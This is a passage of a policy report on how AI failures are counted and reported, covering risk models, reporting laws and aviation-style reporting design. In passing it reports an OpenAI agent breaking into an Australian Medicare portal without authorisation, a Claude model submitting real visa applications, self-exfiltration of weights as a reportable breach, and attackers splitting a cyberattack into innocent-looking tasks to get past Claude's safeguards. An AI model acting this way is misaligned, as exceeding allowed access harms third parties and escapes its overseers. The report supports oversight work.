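One method for estimating AI risk combines four kinds of data: reports from the AI Incident Database, a measure of exposure such as miles driven, an estimate of reporting delays, and Google search trends as a measure of public attention. A statistical model corrects recent months for reports that have not yet arrived, adjusts for exposure, and removes the part of the signal that public attention explains. The model produces a risk level for each month, in standard deviations from the average, and a three-month trend.

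| Phase | Meaning | Rule for a month |
|---|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | Nobody has recorded a case | No cases |
| Rare occurrence | Cases appear sporadically | Low risk, rising |
| Rapid expansion, unmitigated | Cases grow faster than use | Any risk level, rising |
| Endemic, unmitigated | The rate stays high | High risk, not rising |
| Endemic, mitigated | Cases continue at a lower rate and do less damage | Medium risk, not rising |
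| Rare, mitigated | Cases are infrequent and mild because controls work | Low risk, not rising |

For autonomous vehicles, the paper defines "low" as more than 0.3 standard deviations below the average and "high" as 0.3 or more above it. The rules overlap, because a month with low but rising risk fits both "rare occurrence" and "rapid expansion". In the first two phases, authorities could simply keep watch. Rapid expansion or an unmitigated endemic would call for an immediate investigation.

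The software suggests dates on which the series seems to have shifted. A panel of experts then decides whether the phase has changed, weighing those dates against what it knows about the technology and where companies have deployed it. The paper doesn't describe how to appoint such a panel or how it would reach a decision, and in the two case studies the authors made the judgements themselves.

#### Autonomous vehicles

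California's reporting rules allow a rare check of the method. Companies that test autonomous vehicles there must report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. The paper compared these reports with the vehicle incidents in the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. The database had at most 4 incidents a month, while the state reports had up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two series was only 0.12, and allowing for late press reports raised it to no more than 0.20. When the paper applied the phase rules to each series separately, the phases agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with the 9.7% expected by chance.

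The comparison is somewhat unfair to the database. Its series apparently included Teslas under human supervision and a few incidents outside California, so the two lists partly cover different events. The paper also counts 85 months in a period of only 74. Still, the two lists agree so poorly that correcting these problems would hardly make press reports a substitute for mandatory ones.

The authors then read the incident reports themselves and identified three turning points: Waymo's first incident in California in February 2016, Cruise's arrival there by June 2022, and its withdrawal after a crash in October 2023. They take this as evidence that informed people can succeed where the model fails. That seems a bit generous, because they already knew the industry's history and concede that these events changed the number of vehicles on the road rather than how dangerous each one was.

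#### Deepfakes

No mandatory record of deepfakes exists for comparison, so the study used only the 296 incidents in the database from March 2017 to September 2025. It measured exposure by the number of "stars" that users of GitHub, a site for sharing software, had given to eight popular deepfake programs. Stars track programmers' interest, which may be quite different from the number of fakes in circulation.

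The raw count of incidents surged in 2023. After the adjustments, the risk level jumped in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months. An authority that had known this at the time would have had about a year more warning. But the jump was identified in retrospect, with years of later data to confirm it, and a panel in the spring of 2022 might have dismissed it as noise.

Under the six-phase rules, the period since 2022 counts as "endemic, mitigated". The paper instead calls it "unmitigated" because nobody has shown that any measure reduced the risk at a structural level. This reasoning is sensible, but the choice of label depends heavily on the panel's judgment, and the two labels call for very different responses.

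### Estimating the failures nobody recorded

The overlap between two incomplete lists of failures can give a rough idea of how many failures are on neither. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. They mark the fish from one catch, release them and count how many turn up in the next.

Let N be the unknown total number of failures. One list contains n1 of them, another contains n2, and m appear on both. If the lists are independent, a case on one is no more likely than any other case to be on the other. The first list should then contain the same share of the second list's cases as it does of all cases:

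m / n2 ≈ n1 / N, and therefore N ≈ n1 × n2 / m.

In a hypothetical example, one list has 200 AI failures, another has 150, and 30 appear on both. The first list therefore contains one fifth of the second list's cases. If it also contains one fifth of all cases, the total is 1,000 (200 × 150 / 30). The two lists together hold 320 different cases (200 + 150 − 30), so about 680 failures are on neither. With an overlap of only 30, chance alone could move the estimate by roughly 280 in either direction.

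The existing databases aren't independent, because they draw on the same news stories. Suppose that 1,000 failures happened and the press covered 300. If one database lists 200 failures and another lists 150, both taken at random from those 300, they will share about 200 × 150 / 300 = 100 cases. Multiplying the sizes of the two lists and dividing by the overlap then gives 200 × 150 / 100 = 300, which is a good estimate of the number of failures in the news but misses the other 700. The more the two lists depend on the same news stories, the closer the estimate gets to the number of failures the press covered.

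Missed matches have the opposite effect. When Allmendinger and colleagues had a language model group records from their three databases, they told it to keep records apart if it was unsure, because a wrong merge erases an incident. This is sensible for a database, but it would inflate an estimate of this kind. Missing 10 of the 30 matches in the invented example would raise the estimate from 1,000 to 1,500.

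Records such as insurance claims or California's collision reports would be a better comparison for a press-based list, because they are filed whether or not journalists are interested. The OECD plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions to its monitor. These would be somewhat more independent of the press, although lawsuits also attract coverage.

### Harms that no single provider sees

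The formula doesn't account for failures that have no chance of getting onto any list. Diffuse harms are often in this group. They are spread thinly over many people or arise from several systems at once, like the price rises in the German fuel market.

Sometimes there is no known provider to ask. Allmendinger and colleagues classified 3,828 of their 9,001 incidents as deliberate misuse, such as scams and disinformation. In 1,706 of these, the records list no organisation that supplied or deployed the AI system. A developer might find traces of such a scam in its logs, but only if it knew its model was involved.

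For harms like these, surveys and data from the providers are more useful than lists of incidents. Mengesha and colleagues, for example, wanted to know how often a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts, or failed to discourage them, when Americans told it about such thoughts or self-harm. They found 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025 in the AI Incident Database. In the OECD monitor, after removing duplicates and general articles, they found 1 individual case for 2024 and 3 for 2025.

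By one estimate, chatbots gave inadequate answers in 2.4 million conversations with Americans who showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in 2024, and in 4 million in 2025. The estimate starts from OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with such signs. It scales this up to all American chatbot users and multiplies the result by the estimated share of inadequate answers, which fell from about 60% to 8% over the two years as OpenAI's models improved.

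The databases mostly record deaths and injuries, whereas the estimate also counts conversations after which nothing happened, so the gap doesn't mean that millions of injuries are missing. The estimate assumes that people use other chatbots much as they use ChatGPT and get equally good or bad answers, and it could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Unlike the databases, it shows that the share of conversations about suicide or self-harm that went badly fell from 60% to about a third. The total number of bad ones still rose, because these conversations tripled from about 4 million to 12 million.

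All of this was possible only because OpenAI published its figures. As of May 2026, Google had released no comparable data for Gemini, the second most popular chatbot.

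## What the law requires to be reported, and how fast

OpenAI chose to publish its figures on conversations about suicide. A legal duty to report removes that choice, but only for the events the law describes. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes incident reporting (a formal notification to a designated authority) from information sharing (an ongoing exchange among developers, researchers and governments). The EU, California, New York and China have made some reporting compulsory. By early December 2026, the US federal government had demanded reports of AI failures and asked companies to share information, but had not made either a legal duty specific to AI.

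| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Penalty for silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | National market surveillance authority | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious incidents | Left to each member state |
| EU code of practice | Signatories with the most capable general-purpose models | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | Under the AI Act, up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
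| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to an appropriate authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Large frontier developers | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations |
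| China, cybersecurity incident measures | Operators of the affected network | Provincial cyberspace authority; for critical infrastructure, the sector's regulator and the police | 4 hours; 1 hour for critical infrastructure | Fines under cybersecurity law, heavier for harmful concealment |
| US Super Intelligence Force, statement of October 2026 | AI developers | Government and the injured parties | Immediately | None named |
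| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | Organisations that train or test highly capable agents | Centres at NIST and the NSA | Voluntary | None |

The American states cap their fines at fixed sums, while the EU's cap for general-purpose models rises with the company's turnover. The EU could fine a hypothetical developer with a turnover of €20 billion up to 3% of that, or €600 million, which is several hundred times California's maximum for one violation.

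### The two European timetables

The 2, 10 and 15 days in Article 73 are upper limits. A provider must report as soon as it has established that its system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. The limits run from the day it becomes aware of the incident. It may send an incomplete report first and complete it later. A deployer that notices a serious incident must tell the provider immediately, and then the authority. The two-day limit also covers a "widespread infringement", a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states.

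Under Article 73, makers of AI-based medical devices must report only breaches of fundamental rights, because the law on medical devices already requires them to report deaths and injuries.

The AI Act leaves the penalty for failing to report a serious incident under Article 73 to the member states. It caps fines at €15 million or 3% of turnover for a list of other breaches, which includes failing to have a procedure for reporting serious incidents but not failing to report an incident. A company could therefore face different penalties in different countries for the same missed report.

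Article 55 of the Act covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Providers of the most capable ones must report serious incidents "without undue delay", a phrase that sets no fixed deadline. The code of practice, published in July 2025, sets deadlines in days. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, but Meta refused. A company that hasn't signed must still meet its duty under Article 55 and show in some other way that it does.

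The code's deadlines match those of Article 73, but it adds a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, the theft of a model's weights, and a model copying its own weights outside the developer's control. Signatories then send updates at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

### What the 2026 delay changed

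In July 2026 the EU postponed the main duties for high-risk AI systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Article 73 does not appear to have been delayed. The Commission proposed delaying the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which contain the rules for classifying systems as high-risk and the duties of those who build and use them. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, which has applied since 2 August 2026.

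But Article 73 binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among the postponed sections. A provider of recruitment software could argue that no recruitment system is legally high-risk until December 2027, so there is nothing to report before then. This is probably the better reading. If so, the duty exists in law but will have very little effect for another year.

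The Commission's guidance on Article 73 was still a draft in January 2026, when Fernández Ashman and colleagues criticised it. They expected the guidelines to become legally binding that August. But such guidelines only explain how the Commission interprets the law, and a court could interpret it differently even after the Commission adopted a final version.

### Failures with more than one cause

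Fernández Ashman and colleagues criticise the draft for assuming a single faulty system, but it can still work when two systems fail. Suppose a hospital's scheduling agent makes an error, a monitoring system from another company fails to catch it, and a patient is harmed. The patient would have been unharmed if either system had worked, so both systems meet the Commission's "but for" test and both providers must report.

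The test fails when no single system was necessary for the harm. If ten pricing algorithms together raise the price of petrol, and any nine would have raised it just as much, each provider can truthfully say that the harm would have occurred without its product, even though the ten products caused all of it.

They raise a related objection about harm that builds up over many small steps. They argue that the draft would not clearly make reportable an attack like the one Anthropic reported in November 2025, in which the attackers split a cyberattack into tasks that each looked innocent to Claude. This is a fair point about Article 73, but the code of practice covers such attacks better, because a developer that has signed it must report a serious cyberattack involving its model, however many steps the attack took.

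Their final complaint is that the draft gives users, researchers and whistleblowers no structured way to report incidents. Article 85 of the Act lets anyone complain to a market surveillance authority about a suspected breach, and Article 87 extends EU whistleblower protection to people who report one. But neither article gives outsiders a form for describing an incident or requires the authority to treat a complaint as an incident report, so the criticism is still partly valid. California's channel is open to the public as well as to companies, as ITPro's *California has finally adopted its AI safety law* notes.

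### California and New York

California's SB 53 requires all frontier developers, the companies that train sufficiently large models, to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. Only large frontier developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, can be fined under the law for failing to report. The enacted text limits the fine to $1 million per violation, although ITPro wrote in September 2025 that repeat offenders could pay $10 million.

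An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act tied reports to harm on the scale of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage, according to Sidhu and colleagues. The final version shares California's definition, so the two states will require reports of the same events, but by different deadlines. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, her office said developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred. A developer that operates in both states will have to report to New York 12 days before its California report is due.

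### The American federal position

Anthropic reported an incident in which a Claude model submitted visa applications to the State Department, even though it met none of the statutory definitions above. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form and submitted that instead. Nobody was harmed, and there is no sign that the model deceived Anthropic.

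Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, calls the government's response the Super Intelligence Force's first "action". According to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*, the Force declared on 9 October that notifying the authorities and repairing the harm was a critical national security duty and "not optional". It expected companies to cooperate with federal and state law enforcement and make amends to the injured parties, and warned that it would not tolerate late notification or inadequate correction.

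UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* points out that the Force did not explain how it would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored it. A statement by a task force doesn't create a legal duty by itself. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, the Force discussed no new laws or rules at its first formal meeting, on 15 October. It assigned Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to build a system for AI companies to warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards).

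Two days later the Force's head, Jay Clayton, used the visa case to explain why it was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). This implies that reporting was not already mandatory. The statement is best understood as a threat to use whatever powers other laws provide. The threat may still work, since few AI companies want a public quarrel with the White House, but a company that stayed silent could not know what it was risking.

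The practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published on 16 October are more specific and openly voluntary. Their last three items cover coordination with affected parties, notice to the government and information for the public. Organisations should meet any existing reporting duties, such as those for cybersecurity incidents. The agencies also invite them to share details of control incidents and near misses with a centre at NIST and another at the NSA, and to inform the public as early as feasible where appropriate, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The practices are the only text in the table with an explicit request for near-miss reports, and the only one written mainly for training and testing, where most of the known incidents of 2026 took place.

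By November the Force had shifted from threats towards incentives. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that Michael described progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents at a meeting on 12 November. The Force also discussed relief from legal liability, but accounts differ on who would receive it. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, relaying Bloomberg, describes a 12-month limit on liability for cybersecurity incidents, meant to encourage AI companies to report serious ones. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes protection for companies whose defences AI-driven attacks have overwhelmed, and CNA likewise refers to operators of critical infrastructure. This second account seems likelier. Under it,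 the relief would encourage victims to report attacks but would not cover a developer whose own agent had broken into someone else's system.

Voluntary sharing also depends partly on a 2015 law that protects companies when they exchange information about digital threats. The law expires in December 2026 unless Congress renews it.

Other promised steps had not produced a reporting duty by early December:

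- On 4 November, Michael said the Force would set out all the laws that already apply to AI companies "in the next week or two", according to The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*.
- NIST still planned to examine what AI-specific reporting should contain, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.
- On 3 December, companies that had signed the White House's voluntary AI accord agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists these milestones, and none of them concerns reporting incidents to the government.

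The Force has 120 days to make its recommendations, so they are due in the first half of February 2027. Congress could act independently. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, sees signs that mandatory incident reporting to Congress might win large majorities in both parties after the November elections. But he notes that overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, and that it would be hard to get that many for strong AI bills.

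### China's short deadlines

China's reporting deadlines come from cybersecurity law rather than from a law on AI failures. Since 1 November 2025, measures issued by the Cyberspace Administration, the national internet regulator, have sorted incidents into four grades of severity. Ordinary network operators must report any incident above the lowest grade within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure must do so within one. An operator that took reasonable precautions and reported promptly may receive a lighter penalty or none.

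These measures require whoever runs the affected network to report an incident. An AI company must therefore report an attack on its own service, but it has no clear duty under them to report that its agent has attacked another organisation. China's 2023 rules for generative AI services apply directly to providers, which must stop any illegal content they discover, correct the model and tell the authorities. Those rules set no deadline in hours, and they cover what a model writes more than what an agent does.

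### The Medicare break-in under each rule

The dates below assume that each rule applied to OpenAI and that it learned of the Medicare break-in on 12 August, 29 days before it wrote to Services Australia. If it learned earlier, every date would be earlier too.

| Rule | Would it have required a report? | Last day to report if it had |
|---|---|---|
| Article 73 | No: the agent was not a high-risk system and did no serious harm | 27 August |
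| EU code of practice | Possibly, as a serious cybersecurity breach | 17 August |
| SB 53 | No: no death, injury, catastrophic harm or deception of OpenAI | 27 August |
| RAISE Act | No, for the same reasons | 15 August |
| China's measures | Only from the portal's operator, if the incident was severe enough | Four hours after the operator's discovery |
| The Force's statement | Yes, on its wording | 12 August |
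| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | Yes, but voluntarily | None |

Article 73 does not require the event to be reported, whether or not it caused harm, because research into medical spending is not among the uses that the Act lists as high-risk. The Act also exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. Lawyers could argue over whether a test meets that description when the agent has access to the live internet.

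If the agent had been a high-risk system, the reporting deadline would have depended on the kind of harm. Exposing many patients' records might have counted as a large-scale breach of fundamental rights, which has a 15-day limit. The limit is two days for a serious and irreversible failure of critical infrastructure, but Services Australia deliberately switched off a statistics portal and could switch it on again.

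The code of practice comes closest to covering the break-in. OpenAI has signed it, an agent's intrusion into a government server is plausibly a cybersecurity breach, and the five-day deadline starts when the company learns that its model was involved. But the breach may not count as "serious", since Services Australia itself rated the impact as low. OpenAI could also have argued that an intrusion in Australia did not concern the EU, whose rules for these models address risks to the European market.

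California's definition applies whether or not a model has been released, so the event could have been reportable even though OpenAI was running the agent internally. Because nobody was hurt, it could have qualified only if the agent had dangerously deceived OpenAI itself.

China's measures would have required Services Australia to report the break-in. The agency didn't know about it until OpenAI's email, so the four-hour limit would have started only then. A short deadline for the victim doesn't require a developer to tell the victim any sooner.

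Neither Article 73 nor SB 53 requires a developer whose agent has broken into a system to warn the system's owner. Even where a deadline would have forced OpenAI to act in August, the report would have gone to an official in Europe or America, who would have had to pass the warning on to Canberra while the portal remained vulnerable. Only the Force's statement and the voluntary American practices recommend that developers deal directly with the injured party, and both appeared after the portal had closed.

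### Countries without a frontier developer

Like most countries, Australia hosts no company that trains the most capable models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the laws and policies that twenty such jurisdictions, including the EU, had adopted by 30 July 2026. It draws on the original texts and lists each relevant provision separately in four areas: risk assessment, testing, prohibitions and the reporting of serious incidents. It also records where a jurisdiction had no provision.

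Sixteen of the twenty had provisions in at least three of the four areas, but only 22% of all provisions were in binding law. Of the 27 provisions on incident reporting, 19 state no consequence for failing to report. Many of the reporting duties use channels that governments built for other purposes, so they apply to whoever the older law already covered, such as online platforms, supervised firms and organisations that buy or deploy AI. The counts don't distinguish weak provisions from strong ones or measure how often anyone enforces them. But they show that a country can have rules for nearly every stage of a failure and still have no way to make a developer report a failure.

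Some observers still think these countries should concentrate on governing how people use AI models. Schwab and colleagues discuss Anton Leicht, a policy analyst who argues that this would achieve more than trying to constrain American developers, which these countries have little hope of doing. This approach makes sense for a faulty recruitment filter, because the local regulator can reach the firms that use it. It would not have helped with the Medicare break-in, because the agent was working for its own developer in another country and no Australian organisation had deployed it.

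These countries also can't count on receiving the reports that the EU collects. Researchers disagree about how far European AI rules change what companies do elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues cite the view that the code of practice will become a worldwide baseline, because its safety measures apply to the model itself and separate versions for each market would be expensive. The opposing view is that a company can sell the same model everywhere and supply the full paperwork only in Europe. For incident reports, the second view is more convincing, because a report is paperwork that a company can easily withhold from a country that has no right to it.

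None of the twenty jurisdictions obliges anyone to report a near miss. According to Schwab and colleagues' summary, Gomez and others compared SB 53 with the EU AI Act and found that neither law requires near misses to be reported or has a mechanism for adding up related incidents that are each too small to report. An agent could try and fail to enter a dozen government portals without either law requiring its developer to disclose anything.

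## How to design a reporting system that people use

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop in Virginia on its approach to Dulles Airport, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. They told their company, which warned its own pilots but had no way to warn pilots at other airlines, as NASA's *ASRS* recounts.

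Most AI reporting laws cover only harmful events, and a law like that would not have required anyone to report the United flight. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, responded to the crash by creating the voluntary Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). It has run since April 1976, and people who want a reporting system for AI often propose copying it.

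### Seven choices

Wei and Heim studied reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They describe any reporting system in terms of seven design choices.

| Choice | Options | What ASRS does |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning from failures, or holding someone accountable | Learning |
| Who reports to whom | Companies, employees, users, injured people or third parties may report, to a company, a government body or an independent group | Anyone may report to NASA, though most reporters work in aviation |
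| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, situation (a hazard that has met the outside world), near miss or harm | Everything short of an accident |
| Obligation | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary |
| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential at first, then anonymous |
| What follows | Sharing with other bodies, publication, audit or regulatory action | Alerts and publication |

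Whether a reporting system is meant to help people learn from mistakes or to hold companies accountable limits most of the other design choices. People will not volunteer their mistakes to an agency that might fine them, but a system without consequences may let a careless company report its mistakes and carry on as before. Wei and Heim found that few systems pursue both goals, and they suggest building a separate system for each.

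Safety hazards and security flaws also need different disclosure rules, because publishing details of a hazard helps others avoid it, while publishing details of a security flaw can help attackers exploit it.

### How aviation protects the reporter

The FAA expected pilots to distrust a system run by the agency that punishes them. It therefore asked NASA, which does aviation research and has no power over pilots, to receive the reports. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, says that naming NASA as the recipient in legislation, rather than just "a third party", helped build trust.

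FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out what happens to a report:

1. NASA screens it for crimes and accidents. It forwards those reports to the FAA and either the Justice Department or the accident investigators, with the reporter's name attached.
2. For all other reports, NASA can use a detachable strip with the reporter's details to ask questions.
3. NASA stamps the strip with the time, returns it as a receipt and keeps no copy.
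4. It deletes anything else that could identify the reporter or other people involved.
5. It passes urgent information to the FAA and others who need it.

The FAA promises not to ask NASA who filed a report and not to use the report in any enforcement action, except for crimes and accidents. But it can still learn of the violation in some other way, for example from an air traffic controller. In that case the pilot can use the receipt to avoid a fine or a suspended licence, under four conditions:

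- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime or accident and did not reveal a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The pilot filed the report within ten days of the violation, or of the day they knew or should have known about it.

Even then, the FAA can formally find that the pilot broke the rules. This keeps some accountability, especially for repeat offenders, but the FAA gives up using the report itself against the pilot. An early, more generous FAA version promised not to discipline anyone involved in an incident if somebody reported it within five days, unless it involved an accident or serious misconduct. The narrower protection still seems to be enough to get people to report. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) puts the usual intake at more than 10,000 reports a month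 and the total at over 2.3 million.

In February 2026 NASA received 8,846 reports, about 69% of them from airline and private pilots, and issued 36 alerts. It credits the reports with contributing to several changes, including the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which restricts non-essential cockpit activity during critical parts of a flight. NASA is not a neutral judge of its own programme, and it concedes that nobody can know how many accidents the reports prevented.

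The number of incident reports doesn't show how safe aviation or AI is. In a similar aviation scheme for reports within companies, monthly reports fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June, and ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) notes that lower participation may partly explain the drop.

### Compulsory reports and the temptation to stay silent

More than 100 people in the United States died in the 1930s after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine that nobody had tested for safety. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring manufacturers to show that drugs were safe before selling them, and in 1962 it required them to report adverse reactions (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*). Makers and importers of medical devices, and the facilities that use them, must also report to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and patients may report voluntarily.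 Because the FDA is a regulator, a report can lead to a recall.

Mandatory reporting produces a lot of information. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that device manufacturers, which are required to report, file 90% of the reports in MedWatch, the FDA's central database. There is also some evidence that it changes behaviour. In a study by Kesari that they discuss, identity theft complaints fell by an average of 10.1% where companies had to report data breaches to a state's attorney general.

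But companies look for gaps in the rules. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies then failed to report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole.

A simple model shows how strong the temptation to stay silent can be. Let p be the chance that the regulator discovers a failure without a report, and F the cost to the company once the failure is known, including fines, lawsuits and lost customers. Let S be the extra penalty for not reporting. Reporting costs F, while silence costs p(F + S) on average. A company that cares only about money will report if

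p(F + S) > F, or equivalently S > F(1 − p)/p.

If an unreported failure has a one in ten chance of being discovered, the penalty for silence has to be more than nine times the cost of the failure becoming known. California's maximum fine of $1 million would then be enough only if that cost were below about $111,000. If the chance of discovery were one half, the fine would be enough for any cost below $1 million.

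ASRS makes it safer for a pilot to report a violation than to stay silent. The report does not expose the violation to the FAA, and it removes the penalty if the FAA finds out anyway.

The model leaves out conscience, respect for the law and the scandal that follows a cover-up, so it exaggerates how often companies would stay silent. Still, it suggests that a modest fine does little to encourage reporting when outsiders are unlikely to discover a failure. The regulator can raise the fine, make reporting less burdensome or make discovery more likely.

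### How much gets reported

Wei and Heim cite an estimate that the FAA's systems receive reports of 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. This is close to a best case for reporting, because a bird strike often leaves visible evidence and the pilot can report it without admitting a mistake.

NASA also runs a railway reporting system modeled on ASRS, but only 23 of about 800 American railroad companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Having an independent body receive reports is therefore not enough if companies see no benefit in taking part. The public also rarely reports problems to governments. In a European Commission poll, consumers who had a problem with a product told a public agency 10% of the time.

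These figures aren't directly comparable, since one counts collisions, another companies and the third consumers' responses, but together they suggest that the 91% is unusual. Mandatory reporting doesn't guarantee a high rate either. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) notes evidence of low compliance with the duty to report adverse reactions to vaccines.

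### What carries over to AI

NASA's role in aviation safety reporting would be fairly easy to copy. An AI institute that cannot punish companies could receive their reports, remove names and warn other developers. It would also have to tell the people who sent reports what it did with the information, since they have little reason to keep reporting if nothing seems to happen.

The protections are harder to transfer. Thousands of airline pilots file reports each month, so deleting a pilot's name from a report hides the pilot's identity well. Only a few companies are frontier developers, so a rival may recognise the company from the description of an incident alone. Wei and Heim add that developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share even basic facts about their models and training data.

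AI engineers also have no licence that a regulator could suspend, so a promise not to suspend it would not protect them. They are more likely to worry about losing their jobs. In aviation, unions help to run some company-level reporting schemes, but the AI industry has almost no unions.

Aviation and AI differ most in who holds the evidence other than the report. The FAA can do without a pilot's report because controllers, airlines and other crews may have seen the same event. If an AI agent misbehaves during training, the only good record may be the developer's logs. A regulator that promises not to use the developer's report could be left with no evidence, unless it can demand the logs separately.

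Conditions like the FAA's would at least reward prompt reporting. Under a ten-day rule, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare break-in by 22 August 2026 to keep its protection. It wrote to Services Australia 19 days after that date. Even if it had reported in time, an exclusion for crimes might have denied it protection, because entering a government computer system without permission can be a crime. Whoever writes the rules for AI would have to decide how to treat an agent's unauthorised access when nobody at the company intended it.

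Aviation's model fits the organisations that use AI somewhat better. There are many hospitals, for example, and staff at one can learn from a near miss at another. Gailmard and colleagues propose sending reports of AI failures in medical devices to the FDA's existing systems and those in aviation to ASRS, with cross-references for other agencies. This avoids building every system from scratch, but a fault in a general-purpose model could appear as unrelated problems in several databases unless someone compares them.

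### Separate channels for companies, employees and the public

Different groups of people notice different failures. Wei and Heim describe a study of an emergency room in which medical staff identified most of the new incidents, but patients, their families and the hospital's risk managers found others. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of aviation workers.

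The public also needs a reporting channel close to where it uses the product. In the European poll, consumers took problems to the retailer or service provider 81% of the time and to the manufacturer 26% of the time. For AI, the nearest organisation is usually the deployer, so a complaint about a faulty model may not reach its developer unless the deployer passes it on.

Bommasani and colleagues propose compulsory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users. They expect such a system to reveal harms that nobody predicted, prompt companies to fix problems early and improve coordination with government, at a fairly low cost. They would begin with a narrow list of serious harms and expand it as the agency learns from the reports. Gailmard and colleagues recommend much the same, but the two works share several authors, so this is not independent support.

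The Future Society, a nonprofit, has proposed a similar division for a federal database. Companies would have to report deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving weapons of mass destruction, and could choose to report near misses. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, objects that broad requirements would burden companies, produce information of little use and invite lawsuits, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025). He would prefer to focus on critical incidents involving specific capabilities.

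The Future Society's Caroline Jeanmarie argues that taking part in a reporting system would reduce a company's legal risk, because the company could show a court that it had learned from other incidents and acted responsibly. That may be true for a careful company, but fear of lawsuits seems to discourage reporting. In a survey cited by Wei and Heim, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. Some protection for voluntary reports is probably necessary, as long as injured people can still obtain the underlying records.

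Several channels will also produce duplicates. These can be useful when they add details. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the FAA's wildlife database and added details to another 7% that had already come from elsewhere. Duplicate reporting becomes a burden when one company has to report the same event to many agencies in different formats. In the US, 22 federal agencies have created at least 45 cybersecurity reporting requirements, some of which overlap. A single point of contact can reduce this burden. For example, the US Coast Guard's National Response Center takes reports of pollution, rail accidents and suspicious activity at sea and forwards each to the right agency.

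A reporting system also needs enough staff to analyse the reports. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that near misses can be up to 300 times as common as harmful events. If that held for AI, an agency expecting 100 reports of harm a year might also receive as many as 30,000 reports of near misses. Bommasani and colleagues mention an estimate that reviewing mandatory cyber-incident reports will cost billions of dollars over ten years, though they think the benefits will probably be far greater. A government that invites near-miss reports without hiring people to analyse them would repeat the railway scheme's problem, because companies would soon see no point in taking part.

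They also suggest exempting a developer from some mandatory reports if it tests its product sufficiently before release and publishes a summary. This seems unwise, because the most valuable reports are of failures that the tests missed, and the exemption would remove exactly those reports.

### Protecting employees who report

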